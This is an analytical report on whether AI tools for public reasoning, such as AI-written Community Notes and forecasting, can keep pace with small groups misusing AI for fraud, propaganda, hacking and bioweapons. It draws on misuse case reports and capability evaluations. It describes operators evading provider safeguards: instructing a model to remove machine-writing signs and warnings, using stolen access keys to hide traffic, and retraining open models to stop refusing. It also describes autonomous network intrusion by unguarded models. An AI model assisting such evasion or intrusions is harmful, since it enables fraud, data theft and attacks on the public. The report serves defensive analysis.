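# Can AI-Strengthened Public Sensemaking Keep Pace with AI-Enabled Misuse by Small Groups?

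## The proposal and the test it has to pass

Public sensemaking is how a society notices what is happening, checks claims about it, judges what may come next and decides what to do. Newspapers, disease-surveillance offices, courts, parliaments and people arguing online all do some of this work. In the 2020s, some researchers proposed strengthening it with artificial intelligence (AI), partly as a defence against people who use AI to do harm.

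AI reduces the skill and labour needed to cause harm. A fraudster who writes poor English can send fluent letters in twenty languages, and someone who cannot program can have a machine write the code. If the same systems can read, compare and summarise faster than people can, a society could use them to spot such harm sooner and respond to it better. Whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do is an open question, and the answer may differ between kinds of harm. Small-group misuse is the use of AI by one person or a small team, without a state's resources, to gain skill, labour or scale for causing harm. An AI system's uplift is how much more such people can do with it than with the tools they would otherwise have.

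Most of these systems are large language models. Developers train them on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to answer questions and carry out instructions. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor what customers ask for, have the model refuse dangerous requests, and close the accounts of people who persist. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its developer can't monitor them. They can also retrain it to stop refusing.

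Some misuse, such as propaganda and fake recordings, does harm by changing what people believe, so a correction can in principle undo the damage. A pathogen, a break-in at a power station or a theft from a bank account does harm directly, regardless of what anyone believes afterwards.

### Where the idea comes from

One strand of the proposal concerns information in a crisis. For *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) held workshops on invented but plausible crises to study how a democracy could still decide and act in time. They used the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. They worried about several trends, including a contest for attention that rewards striking claims over true ones, and technologies that make it harder to judge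 any single source. *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022), a lay version of the argument in The Star, says that even if it were perfectly clear how to save the world, a decayed information system could still prevent people from doing it.

A claim in Seger (2023), *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), bears more closely on keeping pace. Seger argued that societies need more and more epistemic security to prepare for the crises they face. She did not argue that public reasoning is in an especially bad state, or that the threats to it will get much worse. If she is right, a country could keep its institutions exactly as good as they were and still fall behind.

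Another strand is differential technology development, the idea that people can try to build a protective technology before a dangerous one arrives, even if nobody can stop the dangerous one from arriving. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, took up this idea in his late 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin called his position "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" stands for acceleration. BeInCrypto summarises the programme as speeding up technologies that make the world safer and slowing or restricting those likely to centralise power or create uncontrolled risks. Besides defence of information, Buterin wanted large-scale physical defences, defences against disease and defences for computers, which matter more against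 attacks that don't work by influencing what people believe.

In *Project ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, turned the principle into a list of work on AI and knowledge. He wanted people to speed up the AI abilities that help humanity get correct answers to important questions, to build trustworthy systems and get them into use, and to draft laws against harmful persuasion. He wanted AI advice on questions such as what to do if destructive technology becomes cheap, the situation at the centre of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument. He argued against waiting for better AI to answer such questions, because nobody knows whether AI will be able to analyse a problem like this before or after it can cause one.

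### What Forethought claims and what it concedes

The fullest version of the proposal is *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper argues that markets will eventually build most useful AI applications, but that funders and builders could bring some forward by a few weeks or months, and those with weaker commercial demand by many months or even years. When AI is changing fast, that can determine whether a protective tool exists before the danger it is meant to address. Speeding up a helpful application also has a political advantage over delaying a harmful one, because one group can do it alone, while a delay may require agreement among many. The paper suggests that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably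 permanent disaster) should already be focusing on speeding up helpful applications.

In Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness, Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and their coauthors imagine a forecasting tool that would let anyone type in a question about the future and get back a probability as good as a superforecaster's. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The software would turn the question into several precise ones, look up how often similar things have happened, search for current information and return probabilities with an explanation. *Design sketches* judges existing systems comparable to strong human forecasters. A companion tool would automate open-source investigation, in which journalists and analysts now slowly piece together public records by hand.

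They also concede two weaknesses that matter a lot for misuse. Past frequencies help least on some of the most important questions, and investigation would often be most valuable where the information is most hidden. A person preparing an attack at home with a downloaded model leaves very little in the public record.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on collective epistemics proposes a fact-checking tool that would extend Community Notes, the system on X through which users attach short sourced context to posts, to the whole internet. AI would write the notes early enough to reach readers before a falsehood has spread. The cost, roughly one to ten cents a post, looks like a small obstacle. Getting people to adopt and trust such tools looks harder, since most people will not go looking for them. Other proposed tools would trace a claim to its origin or track how often a public figure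 had been right.

Vaintrob and her coauthors expect most of the benefit to come from deterrence, because fewer people will lie if they know that lying will make them look bad. But a lie can damage someone's reputation only if it can be traced to them. Their description of a high-honesty society covers information shared "at least by non-anonymous actors", and a propagandist with ten thousand disposable accounts has no reputation to lose.

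The risk of misuse is clearest for the coordination tools. In one design, an AI system interviews 3 to 300 people separately, maps where they agree, then drafts a proposal and revises it until they can accept it. In another, an AI auditor checks that a party is keeping an agreement without exposing its secrets. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (April 2026) acknowledges that such tools could help price-fixers, crime rings and coup plotters, could empower bad actors as much as good ones or more, and could strengthen small groups relative to the organisations and states that now hold them in check. The case for building them anyway is that somebody will do so regardless, and that the rest of society can use them to organise against the plotters. The second reason rests on the hope that society will adopt the tools faster than the plotters, but a small crime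 ring has fewer people to persuade than a government does.

Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt, in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, worry most about tools that steer people away from the truth in ways nobody can detect, and about undeserving tools that win trust early and keep it. They also point out that building a good misinformation tracker today takes editorial judgement, which responsible people tend to have more of. Once AI does the building, the scarce input becomes computing power, which is more evenly available to both sides. Rose Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt, in Forethought's *AI impacts on epistemics* (2026), add the risk of deliberate sabotage, since an attacker can generate convincing material that casts doubt on the institutions and tools people rely on to find out what is going on. They think public reasoning could end up much better or much worse than it has ever been. *AI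 Epistemic Risks*, by Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), focuses on AI as a danger to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs.

Nearly all of Forethought's case is design work, consisting of interface sketches, component lists and rough costs. It is mostly about governments, AI companies and the general public. The claim that such tools would reduce misuse depends on an argument Finnveden made in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He argues that most of the risk of human extinction comes from "unforced errors", because almost no powerful people want extinction and he strongly suspects that the others could stop the exceptions from causing it.

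This is persuasive for accidents and less so for attacks. Better information can correct a government that underestimates a danger. But someone who releases a pathogen on purpose isn't underestimating the danger, so the information has to reach someone else who has the power and time to intervene. Finnveden suspects, but is not confident, that it would be good for AI's ability to understand the world to advance ahead of its ability to build new technology, because he fears that the wrong people would misuse new technology, mainly for bioweapons.

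Getting the order right may be hard. Finnveden noted that building things typically gives quicker and clearer feedback than understanding them does. A commenter on the version of *AI for epistemics* posted to the forum LessWrong went further, and argued that AI has improved rapidly at coding and mathematics, where answers can be checked during training, but has been surprisingly unhelpful with long-range strategy or with judging a paper in an unfamiliar field. If that is right, AI acquires the skills an intruder wants before the judgement a defender wants. Forecasting is a partial exception, because anyone can score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

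### From noticing to acting

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt group their tools around three steps: identifying a challenge and the strategies that could meet it, coordinating on those strategies, and implementing them. For a particular misuse, it helps to divide the work into five smaller tasks: noticing that something is happening, checking whether it is real, forecasting where it is heading, deciding on a response, and acting.

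Suppose an intruder, with a language model's help, gets into the controls of a small town's waterworks on a Friday night and raises the dose of a caustic chemical. A sensor has to register the change, or residents have to complain about the taste. An operator has to check that the sensor is working and the reading is correct. An engineer has to estimate how far the bad water will travel by morning, and an official with the authority to close the mains has to decide to do it. Then a warning goes out by text message. If the residents have had a dozen fake alerts that month and delete this one, they drink the water even though the operator, engineer and official did their jobs well. A dead sensor would have had the same effect, even with everybody else competent and willing. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* argues more generally about the last stage that producing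 and spreading good information is not enough, because the people who receive it must also be sensitive to it.

So a tool can do its own task very well without changing the outcome. A forecasting system with an excellent record doesn't help the town if no official reads the forecast.

Some defences depend much less on the public than this. A company that makes DNA to order can screen the orders and refuse dangerous ones without any citizen having to notice or believe anything. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list AI monitoring for pandemic pathogens among their promising applications, but under tools aimed at specific risks, separate from the tools for forecasting and fact-checking. Even advocates of better public reasoning, then, place an important part of the defence against direct attack outside it.

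### Two kinds of harm, four questions

How good a defence has to be depends on how the harm adds up. Cumulative harm grows with the number of attempts that get through. Fraud and most propaganda work this way. A filter that stops half of all scam calls saves roughly half the money, and defenders can improve it the next month. With single-success harm, such as the release of a pandemic pathogen, one attempt that gets through is enough for a catastrophe. A defence that stops nine attempts out of ten still fails if the tenth gets through, and the number of people trying matters as much as the share that defenders catch.

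The division only partly matches the one between harm done through beliefs and direct damage. Theft from bank accounts is direct but cumulative. A forged order or a false missile warning works entirely through belief, yet a single one might be enough if it came at a bad enough moment.

Buterin's reasons for optimism come largely from cases of cumulative harm. Earlier technology caused smog, acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer, and later technology eased them. Each did damage for years while people worked out the remedy. A society that learns from its mistakes can do well against harm of that sort, but it may not get a second try against single-success harm.

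Four questions settle whether a tool works against a given misuse.

1. Does it detect the misuse at all? A note-writing system cannot flag a message that nobody posts in public.
2. Does it detect it in time? The gap between an event and the defender's response is the latency, and the figure to compare it with is how long the attacker needs. A correction that arrives after two days may be fast for a newspaper and useless against a rumour that peaks in six hours.
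3. Does anyone act on what the tool finds? This takes a person or an institution with the authority to respond, and often a public that believes the warning.
4. Does the attacker change course?

The fourth question is the easiest to answer too optimistically. A would-be attacker who expects detection may give up, which is full deterrence. He may instead pick a less protected target, wait, or move from a monitored service to an open-weight model on his own computer. The defender can't tell these responses apart at first, because the alerts stop in every case.

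## Sorting misuse by what it shows before the harm

Defenders can detect misuse in advance only if its preparation leaves something for another person to notice. Fraudsters have to contact their victims, and propagandists have to publish. An intruder has to send traffic to somebody else's computers, where the owner can record the traffic but the public can't see it. A person growing a pathogen may deal with nobody except a few suppliers until people fall ill.

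Much of the evidence on what small groups do with AI comes from the companies that sell it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, closes accounts it catches in malicious use and publishes some of the cases. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they show what people can do with AI but not how many people do it. The report also omits anyone Anthropic failed to catch, and it includes some operations run by governments rather than small groups.

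### Fraud

For a fraudster, AI mostly replaces staff. A romance scam, in which the fraudster feigns love and then asks for money, takes weeks of messages to each victim. Anthropic (2025) documented cases including a romance-scam bot that ran on AI models, a synthetic-identity service and an online store for stolen payment cards. The 2026 cases include a network of fake dating apps.

Others automated routine tasks. One Russian-speaking criminal operation used bots to open accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces, pass the identity checks and set the verified accounts aside for later. It also ran fake verification pages that relayed everything to the real service. Victims completed a genuine identity check and had little reason to suspect anything, while the operator captured their documents and logged-in sessions.

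One person can handle large volumes of data. A French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for access keys that developers had left inside. The operator also ran a shop for stolen card records, with a map of the cardholders' addresses, and a searchable collection of French data that included about 400,000 telecom customer records with bank details.

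These figures count stolen material, not how much money people lost or how much they would have lost without AI. The largest sums Anthropic gives for these crimes are demands. The operation that stockpiled accounts demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of one victim's data. The cases support the claim that AI lets a few people run fraud at high volume, but we can't use them to estimate how much AI added to losses.

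Outsiders can see some of the preparation for fraud. For example, a fraudster has to register an imitation website, and an exchange may notice that a batch of new accounts behave alike. Some fraud starts in public, as scam advertisements in Taiwan did. But the conversation that persuades the victim is usually private, and by then the bank that handles the payment and the victim's family are the most likely to notice. Fraudsters use the same trick on many people, so a report from an early victim can protect later ones.

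### Influence campaigns

The clearest measured case of AI-assisted propaganda is a commercial operation that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that appeared to sell political content to whoever paid. The operation used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalists' work with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 invented news sites, and used more than 250 fake commenting accounts to help promote them.

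Few real people seem to have responded to the campaign. Anthropic placed it in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation spreads beyond its starting point. Content in that category appears on several platforms, with no evidence that people outside the operation picked it up. Most content in the nine influence cases Anthropic describes drew little or no authentic engagement.

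One of the nine did much better, and Anthropic rated it two categories higher. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce scripts and posts for a radio station. The operation was state-directed, so it isn't small-group misuse, but it helps explain why the 70 websites failed. The operator had an FM station and local outlets that carried its material. AI makes text easy for everyone to produce, but a small group with no audience still has to find people who will read it.

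The campaigns' low engagement is only partly reassuring. Anthropic stopped several of them before they could build a following, which partly explains the low numbers, and the campaigns that nobody has caught may be more effective.

Influence campaigns leave more public traces than any other kind of misuse discussed here, since the harm requires people to read the material. Investigators tied the LKM sites, which looked like independent local newsrooms, to one operator because the domains were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and the sites shared the same hosting. People outside AI companies can often look up such records too. In the Central African case, Anthropic began its review after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. That tip is the best evidence in these cases in support of the automated open-source investigation that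 Forethought wants to build.

An AI company can see a campaign while its operators are still choosing targets and drafting articles, but it can't see what happens to the material after publication. A social media platform usually sees the campaign only once posts are circulating. The operators know that both are watching, and they asked Claude to remove signs that its text was machine-written. In a case tied to Russian state media, they also told it to drop its warnings that claims were unverified.

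### Cyberattack

AI adds both skill and labour to a break-in, and its skill has risen quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, measures this skill with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an AISI range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network with a planted way in. AISI found that it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

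AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder test. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders did not plant a way in, and experts reviewed the design's security. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to see whether a model could find and exploit a way in by itself.

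OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and a fault in the testing equipment cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours in the headline and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do before in its cyber ranges.

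The conditions matter a lot for what this says about real attackers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets them out most fully:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse or limit help with hacking. The result applies to someone who has an unguarded model, and an ordinary customer doesn't.
- The network had automated security controls but no team watching and responding. Whether staff would have noticed the intrusion, and thrown the model out, remains unknown.
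- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker stands after getting a foothold, so the test says more about moving through a network than about breaking into one.
- The network was smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems and no real users. That gave the models fewer ways in and also less to find their way around. They had no internet access.

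AISI nevertheless calls the result a floor, since a pass shows only that a model can do at least this much. An outside test by the security company Irregular, which set GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, suggests where the limits lay. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "elite".

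Criminals have done serious damage with weaker models. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes a 2025 case in which extortionists used Anthropic's programming tool against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious bodies. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware.

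The best example of uplift is a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. Anthropic counted 42 targets, and the activist broke into at least 14. The stolen data included a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, with people's political opinions. The activist then built a search engine over tens of millions of rows of stolen data and put it on the dark web, where anyone could look up supporters of the targeted movement by name. Anthropic judges that a year earlier, a campaign of this size would have needed many skilled operators.

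Attacks have also become faster. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate took over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Most of this was theft, but one crew claimed that it could also control physical equipment, by remotely changing the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

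The techniques were mostly old. Anthropic found that none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack, although the French activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view from the victims' side. Its report *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in late November 2026, describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and that good standard practice would have prevented nearly all of what the agency saw.

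Only three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts saw no rise in exploitation to match the large number of newly discovered vulnerabilities. Both observations can be true, because attackers may be exploiting old vulnerabilities faster without yet making much use of the new ones. If so, the worst effects of the autumn's discoveries are still to come, unless defenders install the fixes first.

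Before the harm, the target holds almost all the evidence of a cyberattack. The AI frameworks that the NCSC studied try everything, which makes them noisy and easy for a competent security team to spot. The agency warns that later versions may be stealthier. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage group already had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild the malware whenever they did. The public usually learns of a break-in when stolen data appears for sale or a service stops working, so citizens have nothing to fact-check beforehand.

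### Biological attack

In biology, the worry is that AI could give an untrained person the skills to make a dangerous virus. Researchers have studied this with written and computer-based tests, which measure whether someone can find the right answer, and with laboratory trials, which measure whether they can do the physical lab work. The two sets of results should be considered separately.

On written tests of laboratory planning, troubleshooting and biological knowledge, the best models already outperform human experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) examined how such models affect the performance of people without training in biology, using eight sets of tasks and two groups of participants. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds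 and could program, did longer computer-based tasks, typically one each. The groups are small, and none of the participants did any laboratory work, so even a large gain on these tasks would not show whether a novice could carry out the physical steps.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the one large trial of the physical steps. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the best language models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off, and the other 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with no instruction beyond safety. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together stand in for making a virus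 from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Four people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference small enough to be consistent with chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, one of the core tasks. In that group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, and they did so about six days sooner. The gap in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

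So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect an effect. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest reduction to an increase of about two and a half times. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, overestimating both how well the novices in each group would do and how much AI would help.

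The novices' ratings and the models' errors suggest why the help was so limited. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to handle things. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required choosing pieces of DNA, and a beginner can't easily tell when an answer is wrong.

The trial doesn't settle the matter, for three reasons. The models date from mid-2025, and AI has improved a lot since. The participants were novices, whereas a small group might include one trained biologist, who could judge a model's answers and ask better questions. The organisers also supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to arrange all of that and join the steps together, so the trial leaves out much of the difficulty.

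Most of the outside evidence would also come from the missing part. A company that sells equipment or makes DNA to order can see a suspicious purchase, and an AI provider can see a suspicious series of questions. A neighbour or a journalist would probably see nothing. The first public sign may be sick people, and if the pathogen spreads between humans, the attacker will already have had the one success they needed.

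### How long the AI provider keeps its view

In all four kinds of misuse, the AI provider may see something that outsiders can't. It loses that view once the attacker can download a model good enough for the job. The best measurements of how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones concern hacking. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months, and its later tests found narrower gaps. AISI warned that the pattern might not hold for the recent jumps in ability that began with Claude Mythos Preview.

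If the older gap held, open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. They would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, between May and September 2027. These dates are extrapolations from a trend that AISI itself distrusts, so they could easily be wrong by months. The lag also protects some targets better than others. A fraudster who wants fluent letters loses little by downloading an older model. Someone who wants to break into a well-defended network has much more reason to wait for a stronger one, or to steal access.

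Stealing access is already common. The French activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys for AI services, mixing its traffic with that of the keys' owners. The provider still sees such requests, but they appear to come from an honest customer.

The times in the table below are rough estimates from these cases and trials. The one for fraud is the least certain.

| Misuse | Public traces beforehand | Time from preparation to harm | How the harm adds up | Who is placed to see it |
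|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Some: imitation websites, advertisements, reports from earlier victims | Probably days to weeks | Cumulative | Banks, marketplaces, platforms, victims and their families |
| Influence campaign | Many: the sites, accounts and articles themselves | Weeks to months to build the outlets and find an audience | Mostly cumulative; a single forgery at a critical moment could be enough | Platforms, journalists, outside investigators, the AI provider during drafting |
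| Cyberattack | Few: mainly signs in the target's own records | Hours from first access to mass theft; days to weeks for a campaign against many targets | Cumulative for theft; possibly single-success for critical infrastructure | The target's security team, its software suppliers, the AI provider |
| Biological attack | Almost none | Probably months, since few novices finished the core tasks in eight weeks even in a ready-made laboratory | Single-success for a pathogen that can cause a pandemic | DNA and equipment suppliers, the AI provider, close associates; health services only after release |

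## Checking public claims with AI-written notes

Propaganda is more visible to the public than other kinds of misuse, so fact-checking should be most likely to work against it. The largest live trial of AI fact-checking is on Community Notes. X, then called Twitter, launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021 so that users rather than the company would decide which posts needed correcting. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built their own versions.

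Volunteers on X write short notes on posts, with a link to a source. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm, whose code and data X publishes, then sorts the notes into three groups. X shows notes with "helpful" status to everyone under the post and hides those with "not helpful" status from ordinary users. The rest wait for more ratings, and most never reach either status. In September 2025, X began allowing AI programs to write notes, but not to rate them.

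### How the bridging algorithm works

Under a simple majority vote, the larger political camp would decide which notes appear. X uses a bridging algorithm instead, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both rate as helpful. It codes the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one from a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

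The overall mean is the average rating across the whole system, and the rater intercept is how generous one person's ratings tend to be. The rater factor is that person's position on a scale, which the algorithm works out from past ratings. The note factor is the note's position on the same scale. Nobody labels the raters' politics, but on X the scale has roughly matched the left-right political divide.

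When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive, and the algorithm predicts a good rating on that basis. The note intercept is the approval that remains after accounting for this effect. A note gets a high intercept only if raters like it more than their side would predict, which in practice requires support from both sides.

Suppose 40 people rate two notes. Thirty belong to camp A, with a rater factor of +1, and the other ten belong to camp B, with a rater factor of −1. They are all equally generous, so their rater intercepts are zero. The overall mean is 0.2.

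| | Helpful ratings in camp A | Helpful ratings in camp B | Share of all raters | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second note | 21 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

The first note is more popular. The algorithm predicts its ratings with an intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 gives camp A's rating of 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 gives camp B's rating of 0. The second note has a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.5. X's documentation has for years set the standard threshold for helpful status at an intercept of 0.40, though X often revises the algorithm and attaches further conditions. By that threshold, X shows the second note and not the first. In this simple case, the intercept is the average of the two camps' averages, minus the overall mean, so the 20 extra people in camp A don't raise the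 first note's intercept.

Further conditions include a practical minimum number of ratings and a filter that holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, puts the minimum at about ten ratings for helpful status and five for rejection.

A high score means that both camps approve of a note, which is good but incomplete evidence that the note is true. Where researchers have checked notes for accuracy, the results are encouraging. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. Drafts that nobody has approved lack this evidence, and they can still spread. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note that wrongly said an MSNBC video of a crowd in Boston came from 2017.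 The note never reached helpful status, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted.

### How X's AI writer works

X published the design of its AI writer, the Community Writer, in September 2026. It starts from posts that users have already questioned, which X sorts into four feeds by how strongly people have complained. The smallest feed receives about 430 posts a day, each with several explicit requests for a note. The largest receives about 24,000 a day and requires only one indirect sign of doubt, such as a user asking X's chatbot Grok "is this true?"

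Complaints take time to accumulate. In June 2026, the median post was about ten hours old when it entered the smallest feed and about three hours old when it entered the largest. A tenth of the posts in the largest feed entered it within nine minutes of being posted.

A statistical model then estimates which posts are likely to get a helpful note and drops the others, keeping 17% in the largest feed. Two versions of Grok research each remaining post on the web and on X, and each writes up to three draft notes. Either can skip a post if it doesn't seem misleading or the sources are insufficient. The system picks the best draft from each version and passes it through several filters. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares it with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed. A third examines screenshots of the post and the cited pages to check, for instance,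 that a source about an old photograph shows the same photograph as the post.

After submitting a note, the AI writer checks the ratings every minute. It deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings, so that volunteers don't waste time on them. If a note is still waiting one hour or three hours after submission, the writer may try a revised version.

Only a small share of posts end up with a helpful note from the AI writer. Over four weeks, 682,889 posts entered the largest feed. The writer drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981, and 946 of those posts got a helpful note. Across all the feeds, it drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted roughly 40,000, of which about 3,600 succeeded.

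Even so, the writer supplied 41% of all notes proposed on X that month and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. It therefore produced nearly four times as many helpful notes per rating as the other writers did.

Miller and colleagues also report that the daily number of helpful notes, from humans and AI together, rose by 86% between the four weeks before X admitted the first AI writer and the four weeks ending on 20 September 2026. They say the AI's notes add to what people write. In June, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human note.

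But AI may also have replaced some human work. DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing*, an item for the online publication Indicator, that X's AI writer produced 55% of September's helpful notes. For every 100 helpful notes a day before, there are now 186, of which X's writer supplies about 102. That leaves 84 from human writers and everyone else's bots, so people now produce at least 16% fewer helpful notes than before. AI may not be the cause, because volunteers were already leaving. Indicator found that only 29% of people who began writing notes in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later.

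The system covers a small part of what people read, since posts in the largest feed account for 8.1% of all views on X. Most of the rest is presumably harmless, so a better test is how many of the posts that people corrected ever entered that feed. About 73% did. The AI writer could not have helped with the other 27%. The feeds also depend on somebody being suspicious, so a falsehood that circulates only among people who believe it may never enter one.

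### Are the AI's notes better than people's?

Two outside studies got opposite raw results. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, covers 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. AI wrote 31,464 of them, and 18.0% of those reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of the human notes.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It submitted 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Human notes reached helpful status more often (18.0%) than AI notes (13.1%).

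The two studies compared different things. R Street counted human notes on any post, while AI writers could work only on posts that users had flagged. Flagged posts attract more raters, which helps a note succeed. Li and Bakker removed this advantage by comparing notes on the same posts, but their AI had to wait for the flags. Where a post had both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51. The algorithm pulls every note's score towards zero with a fixed strength that only enough ratings can overcome, so a late note, with fewer ratings, scores worse than an equally good early one.

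Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. First, they compared individual ratings on the scale from 0 to 1. Centrist and left-leaning raters rated AI notes about 0.1 higher than human ones, but right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher. That gap matters because the system requires both sides to agree. Second, they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Slightly more of the AI notes would have reached helpful status, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The results suggest that AI notes are at least as good as human ones on the same posts, but they don't show that more AI notes will reach readers.

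The AI did best on health and on conspiracy theories, where there are plenty of authoritative sources. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and Li and Bakker point out that their writer had no tools for detecting it. This is a serious gap in a defence against AI-enabled misuse. R Street found that AI writers label posts as manipulated media three times as often as people do. The label records only what the writer alleges, so the higher rate does not confirm R Street's view that AI writers are good at spotting manipulated media.

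AI note writers also take posts too literally. In Li and Bakker's trial, critical raters called the AI's notes unnecessary more often than human-written ones (37% versus 26%), frequently because the post was a joke or an opinion. R Street describes a note that accurately traced the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a pop-culture joke.

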